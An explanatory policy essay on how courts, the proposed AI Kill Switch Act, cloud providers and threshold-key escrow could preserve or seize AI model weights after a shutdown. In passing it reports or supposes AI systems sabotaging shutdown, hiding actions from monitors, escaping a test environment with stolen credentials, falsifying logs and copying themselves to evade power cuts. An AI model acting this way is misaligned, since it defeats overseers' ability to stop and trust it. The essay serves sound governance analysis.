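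A national security justification would strengthen the government's case. Lu agrees that safety and security are compelling interests, so a court would mostly be deciding whether the order was narrow enough. Courts also allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, and a model helping someone carry out an attack might qualify. But the emergency would justify stopping the model much more clearly than reading its weights, because once the provider has shut down the servers and locked the files, the government usually has time to ask a judge for a warrant.

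Companies also have weaker privacy claims than individuals. The Supreme Court held so in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), and added that regulators may check whether a company is obeying the law. The phone cases that Lu relies on depended on how much a phone reveals about its owner's life, and model weights reveal very little about anyone's life. Lu points out that training data may contain medical or financial details, but that would be a good reason for an order to cover the weights and not the data.

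A developer might do better to argue that the weights are its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them, and the weights of an unreleased model are probably trade secrets. That argument could make a handover very expensive for the government, but might not prevent it.

### Ordering the developer to decrypt

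The government can avoid most of these difficulties by ordering the developer itself to produce readable weights, because then nobody has to build a backdoor and the provider doesn't have to break a promise to a customer.

An individual in this position might invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. US courts disagree about whether it lets a suspect refuse to unlock a phone. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have this protection, reasoning that the state creates them and keeps a right to inspect their records.

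Employees can't refuse on the company's behalf either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so would incriminate that person, but prosecutors may not use the act of handing them over as evidence against that person. An engineer who controls a developer's key manager could therefore have to help decrypt the checkpoints even if they risked personal prosecution.

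A passphrase that exists only in someone's memory might be different. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court allowed a union official to refuse to testify about where missing records were, because answering would have required him to reveal the contents of his own mind. But a developer would be reckless to let access to a model that was very expensive to train depend on one person's memory. If the keys are in hardware that several employees can operate, the company has to find one who will comply.

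A developer that refuses faces contempt of court, which judges use to compel obedience as well as to punish. Lavabit's fine of $5,000 a day would total $95,000 over the 19 days of the June suspension, which a leading AI developer would hardly notice. Courts can set much steeper fines. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $350,000 for producing data from Donald Trump's account three days late, under a penalty that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Over 19 days, that penalty would total about $26 billion. A judge can also jail executives until the company complies.

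None of this works if the key no longer exists, because a court can't use contempt to force someone to do the impossible. Destroying a key to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. That should deter most executives, but if one destroyed the key anyway, the penalty would not recover the weights. The government would therefore want the files and any key the provider holds secured before the developer learned of the order. If the developer uses AWS's external key store, the government would also need a separate order to AWS, because the developer can't remove AWS's layer of encryption from the data keys.

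Keeping the keys abroad offers an American developer little protection. US courts can order a company to produce anything it controls, including property held in another country or by a subsidiary. If foreign law forbids disclosure, the judge weighs the two countries' interests and may still order it. A developer might instead give its key to an independent foreign company. A court would probably find that the developer still controls the key if the contract lets it require that company to use the key. A developer that has given up that right can truthfully say it cannot comply, but its own access to the weights then depends on the foreign company.

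A foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States is much harder to compel. It could ignore the fines, and American investigators would have to ask its home government for help, usually through a treaty process that takes months. In the meantime, its American cloud provider could stop its servers and block access to its files. But if the developer had encrypted its checkpoints before uploading them, the provider would have only ciphertext to give the court.

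## Proposals for preserving weights after a shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act, provider duties and shared keys

Punishing a developer can't restore a destroyed key, so weights would be preserved more reliably if the law made someone responsible for preserving them before an emergency. That could be the developer, the cloud provider, or several parties who each hold part of a key. A bill in the US Congress puts the duty on the developer. Researchers have described roles for providers that could support a similar duty, but splitting a key among several parties is still mostly an idea.

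### The duty on developers in the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website is a draft stamped 13 July, so the introduced version may differ slightly.

The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts.

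A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operational data a running system records) "as soon as practicable". It would also have to notify users and confirm to DHS that it had complied. The duty to preserve would begin only with the order, so the developer would learn of the suspension while it still controlled its keys.

| Matter | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
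|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The developer keeps the weights and telemetry | For how long, and in what form |
| Verification | DHS uses audits, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review | Whether anyone must test that the weights still load |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, and $2 million a day for other violations | Whether a destroyed key counts as one day's violation or a continuing one |
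| Appeal | The developer can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | What happens to the preserved copy afterwards |

The most useful check would be for the developer to load the preserved weights while an inspector watched, which would show that both the file and the key worked. An inspector who only found 2 TB of encrypted files in the right place could miss that nobody could read them. The U.S. House text allows a loading test but does not require it.

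At the maximum rate, a violation lasting as long as the 19-day suspension in June would cost $380 million, compared with $95,000 at Lavabit's rate. The bill exempts minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, but a company can't correct the loss of its only key. Although an appeal does not suspend the order, the right to appeal gives the developer another reason to keep the weights, since winning would be of little use if it had destroyed them.

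The term "model weights" might also exclude the optimizer data in a checkpoint, which would leave the developer free to delete that data. The bill directs DHS to consider moving users to an earlier version of a system but does not require anyone to preserve that version or its key.

DHS would not receive a copy of the weights. It could subpoena documents, but it is doubtful that weights count as documents, and Anadolu Agency notes that the bill would not give the department direct access to developers' servers. The bill covers stopping and preserving a model, but it doesn't clearly provide for locking the developer out of its files or handing over the weights.

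On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The rival FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bill's provisions on audits, suspension and penalties, but mentions no duty in the bill to preserve weights.

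### Unreleased models and internal tests

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, if the company offers "such technology" to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first year because it had no earlier revenue, and Fable 5 could not have met the test when the government suspended it. DHS could change the definitions by rule, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and annually after that.

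An unreleased checkpoint may be exempt for the same reason. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The bill could also be read more broadly, because its definition of covered technology depends on training cost and does not mention release. Under that reading, a company might qualify through one successful product and then have to follow the rules for all its models that were expensive to train. Even so, an order would preserve the weights of the model involved in the incident, but probably not those of a more capable successor training on the same servers.

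The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Anadolu Agency, the models escaped a test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Because the incident began during an evaluation, Anadolu doubts that it would have triggered the bill's emergency powers.

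DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and another company's live servers are neither controlled nor simulated. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the entire incident was part of a test. Congress could remove the ambiguity by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

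### What the bill omits about keys and clouds

The bill does not mention encryption or keys, although a developer could store its weights only in encrypted files. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format for language models. The format is designed for the case where an attacker has the whole file, and it aims to make it impossible in practice to use the model "in any way" without the right key. The design relies on a separate service to protect the keys.

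A developer that kept the encrypted weights but destroyed the keys could claim to have preserved the weights. A court would probably reject that claim because it would make the duty to preserve them pointless, but the weights would already be unrecoverable. The bill could rule out that claim by requiring the developer to preserve every key, password and piece of software needed to load the model.

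Cloud computing appears in the bill only as a way to price training. But a provider that runs someone else's model could be a covered entity, because the definition includes any company that operates a covered system, offers it as a hosted service and earns enough from it. AWS might meet this test for a model it serves through Bedrock. It would probably not meet it by renting servers or storage to a developer, so an order to AWS might protect the served copy but not the developer's own checkpoints.

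### Duties for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues suggest four roles for cloud providers in enforcing AI rules. None of them involves preserving or surrendering weights, so the last column below is an inference about how each role might help.

| Role | What the provider would do | Possible use in preserving weights |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and other sensitive data from attackers | Protect the stored files, and any keys the provider holds |
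| Record keeper | Keep high-level records of customers and their computer use | Show where a developer trained a model and may have stored it |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the type of work and the amount of computing | Help confirm that the developer has disclosed all its large training runs |
| Enforcer | Limit or withdraw computing from customers that break the rules | Stop the work and lock the accounts |

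They compare these roles with duties that other businesses already have. Banks identify customers and report suspicious payments, and some countries require communications companies to retain records for a fixed period. A retention duty is the closest model for preserving weights, because the company has to keep the material safe without judging what it means.

Heim and colleagues try to protect customers' confidentiality by using information that providers mostly already have, such as billing records, electricity use and network traffic. From this, a provider may be able to infer whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. In one set of experiments, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers warn that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator, and that a customer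 could disguise its work.

They reject giving providers general access to customers' code and data. When a regulator needs more detail, they suggest customers use confidential computing to prove a particular fact, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. They also say this technology could prevent governments from compelling providers to hand over sensitive data. A provider following their approach would therefore be well suited to guarding encrypted weights but, by design, unable to hand over readable ones.

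A preservation duty could fit within those limits. On receiving an order, the provider would cancel pending deletions, copy the encrypted files and their encrypted data keys, and keep both until a stated date. It would also report which root keys the files depended on and who held them. The government could then send a second order to the holder of any external key, preferably before the holder learned of the first.

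The provider may have its own reasons to protect the developer. If it loses money when a model goes offline, it might delay its response or alert the developer. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and a developer are partners, and point to the close ties between Amazon and Anthropic and between Microsoft and OpenAI. They recommend outside scrutiny of such partnerships and suggest a whistleblower scheme.

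### Carrying out an order

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it. They examine cutting electricity to data centres and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly. Backup power could also keep a system running, as it did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

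Officials could go to court, but Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that this could take long enough for a rogue system to copy itself elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues' criticism also applies to how the AI Kill Switch Act treats weights. The bill names the officials who decide, the agencies they consult and the deadlines for appeal, but has only one line on preserving weights. It handles shutdown better, since companies would have to build the controls in advance and DHS would publish voluntary standards within 180 days. The bill doesn't clearly require DHS to write similar standards for preservation.

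This could matter in one of the paper's scenarios, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm falsified logs. The developer has no control over the agent or its hardware.

In that case, the firm that had the fine-tuned weights might earn far less than the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer might be covered by the bill, but it could preserve only the original model. The data centre's owner could secure the disks but might not have the keys. The telemetry would be misleading even if it were perfectly preserved, because the agent had falsified it. If officials managed to cut the power, they would erase any weights held only in the servers' memory.

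### A key that any two of three holders can use

Shared custody of the decryption key would reduce dependence on any one company. For example, a developer, a court-appointed custodian and a regulator could each hold one share of the key, and any two of them together could decrypt the weights. This is called a threshold key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret like this in 1979.

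The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. To split a secret number *s*, a computer picks a random number *r* and a public prime number *p*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *rx* mod *p*.

The developer receives *f*(1), the custodian *f*(2) and the regulator *f*(3). The computer then erases *s* and *r*.

For a small example, let *s* = 5, *r* = 7 and *p* = 17. The three shares are 12, 2 and 9. If the custodian and the regulator combine theirs, they can calculate that the line rises by 9 − 2 = 7 at each step. Going back two steps from the custodian's share gives 2 − 14 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17, the secret. The regulator can't learn anything about the secret from the 9 alone, because every possible secret would produce a 9 for some value of *r*. A real key would use numbers far too large to guess.

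The developer could continue to use its own key for everyday work. Its software would encrypt each data key twice, once under the working key *e* and once under the shared custody key *c*. Storage would then contain

Encrypt(*e*, *d*), Encrypt(*c*, *d*), Encrypt(*d*, file).

If *c* is a public-key system, the developer can use the public key to encrypt and save a checkpoint without anyone's help. The three holders would split only the private key, which decrypts it. The developer would have to encrypt the files before uploading them, because AWS's external key store adds a layer of encryption that only AWS can remove.

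Whoever reassembles the private key could secretly keep it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use its share separately and contribute a partial result. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this with three sites that analyse data together without any site holding the complete key. But in its scheme all three sites must take part, so a developer in a similar arrangement could make the weights unreadable by destroying its share.

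### Failures that shared keys prevent and create

If any two shares were enough to reconstruct the key, the custodian and the regulator could decrypt the checkpoint even after the developer had destroyed its working key and its share.

| Event | Result with a threshold of two |
|---|---|
| The developer destroys its keys | The custodian and regulator can still decrypt the files |
| The custodian goes out of business and loses its share | The developer and regulator can decrypt the files and create new shares |
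| A thief steals one share | The thief learns nothing about the key |
| The regulator acts without a court's approval | It fails if both other holders refuse to help |
| The custodian and regulator secretly cooperate | They can read the weights without the developer's consent |
| A thief steals two shares and the encrypted files | The thief can read the weights |
| The developer uploads a checkpoint without adding the custody key | The shares cannot open it |

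The threshold affects the risks of loss and theft in opposite ways. Suppose each holder has an independent 1 percent chance of losing its share in a given year. The chance that at least two lose theirs is

3(0.01)<sup>2</sup> − 2(0.01)<sup>3</sup>,

or about 0.03 percent, compared with 1 percent for a key with one holder. If all three shares were necessary, the chance of losing the key would rise to about 3 percent. Requiring all three would make theft much harder, though, because a thief would have to rob every holder. These percentages are only illustrative, and the calculation fails if one event can affect several holders, for example because they all store their shares with the same cloud provider.

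Collusion is harder to prevent because the custodian and the regulator both answer to the same state. If they can recover the weights after the developer has destroyed its keys, they can also read them while the developer objects. No choice of threshold avoids this, because any arrangement that can preserve the weights without the developer also makes it technically possible to hand them over without its consent. The developer would have to rely on the custodian to refuse to act without a court order. Adding more key holders, perhaps including one abroad, could make secret cooperation harder, but it would also slow legitimate recovery.

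The developer could also cheat by encrypting the wrong data key under *c*. The provider could see that a second encrypted key was attached to the file, but not whether it worked. The custodian could test a random sample of files with the developer's help. If a tenth of the files in a checkpoint had bad keys, a random sample of 22 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The holders should run these tests on the developer's premises, since each successful test exposes part of the model.

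Copies made outside the arrangement are another weakness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people at a developer have access to weights because training a large model involves many teams. With a copy made before the custody key existed, the developer or a thief could run the model without any of the key holders. The developer would also still have its working key, so the provider would have to block the developer's access to the stored files.

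### Whether anyone has proposed this for weights

The two-of-three arrangement described here is an inference from established cryptography. No prominent proposal appears to use it for preserving AI weights after a shutdown, although less visible ones may exist.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closest to this idea in discussing purpose-built devices that would hold weights behind a very limited interface. It suggests they could support international agreements by letting countries verify commitments about where and how a model runs. This would be a form of custody, but it relies on trusted hardware and does not require several parties to share a decryption key.

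Other researchers have proposed splitting the model instead of the key. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), separate servers each run some of a model's layers, and they cannot reconstruct the whole model if at least one is honest. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) also changes the weights over time, so that pieces copied at different moments don't fit together. Its purpose is commercial, since participants with the complete model could use it without paying.

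Both designs would obstruct a handover but could also make preservation harder. An order to one server's owner would secure only part of the model, and the rest might be useless without it. If the weights change over time, every participant would have to save its piece at the same moment.

### The Clipper chip and "Keys Under Doormats"

Governments have tried escrow before, where someone else stores a key in case the authorities need it. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Two federal agencies would each store half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls.

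A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip checked the data that investigators needed with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find a false entry that passed. The plan also met strong public opposition, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and twelve other security specialists, sets out the main technical case against giving governments special access to encrypted data. They argued that such access would force companies to keep keys they could otherwise delete, make systems more complicated and therefore less secure, and create collections of keys that would attract attackers. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company operating in many countries could face the same demand from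 all of them.

These objections are weaker for a scheme that covers only a few AI developers. Clipper was meant for a mass market and had to work during live calls. A custody key for weights might cover fewer than a dozen companies, and the holders could keep their shares offline and take days to use them, so the system would be much simpler. Developers already need long-lived keys for stored checkpoints, but escrow would make it harder for them to erase old checkpoints by destroying a key.

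Custody keys for model weights would be a more attractive target than Clipper keys. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed one device's calls, while a stolen custody key could expose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The thief would also need the encrypted files, but the best state hacking agencies might be able to steal both. If the United States required a share of the key, Britain or China could demand one too, and each new holder would give attackers another target.

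A government could reduce this risk by requiring developers to create the shares only after an order. Attackers would then have no permanent store of keys to target, and developers that never faced an order would not have to give up a share. But a developer would have to cooperate just when it had most reason to refuse, and it could destroy its working key before anyone else received a share. Permanent escrow avoids that problem but exposes every covered model to the risk of theft, including those that no government ever suspends.
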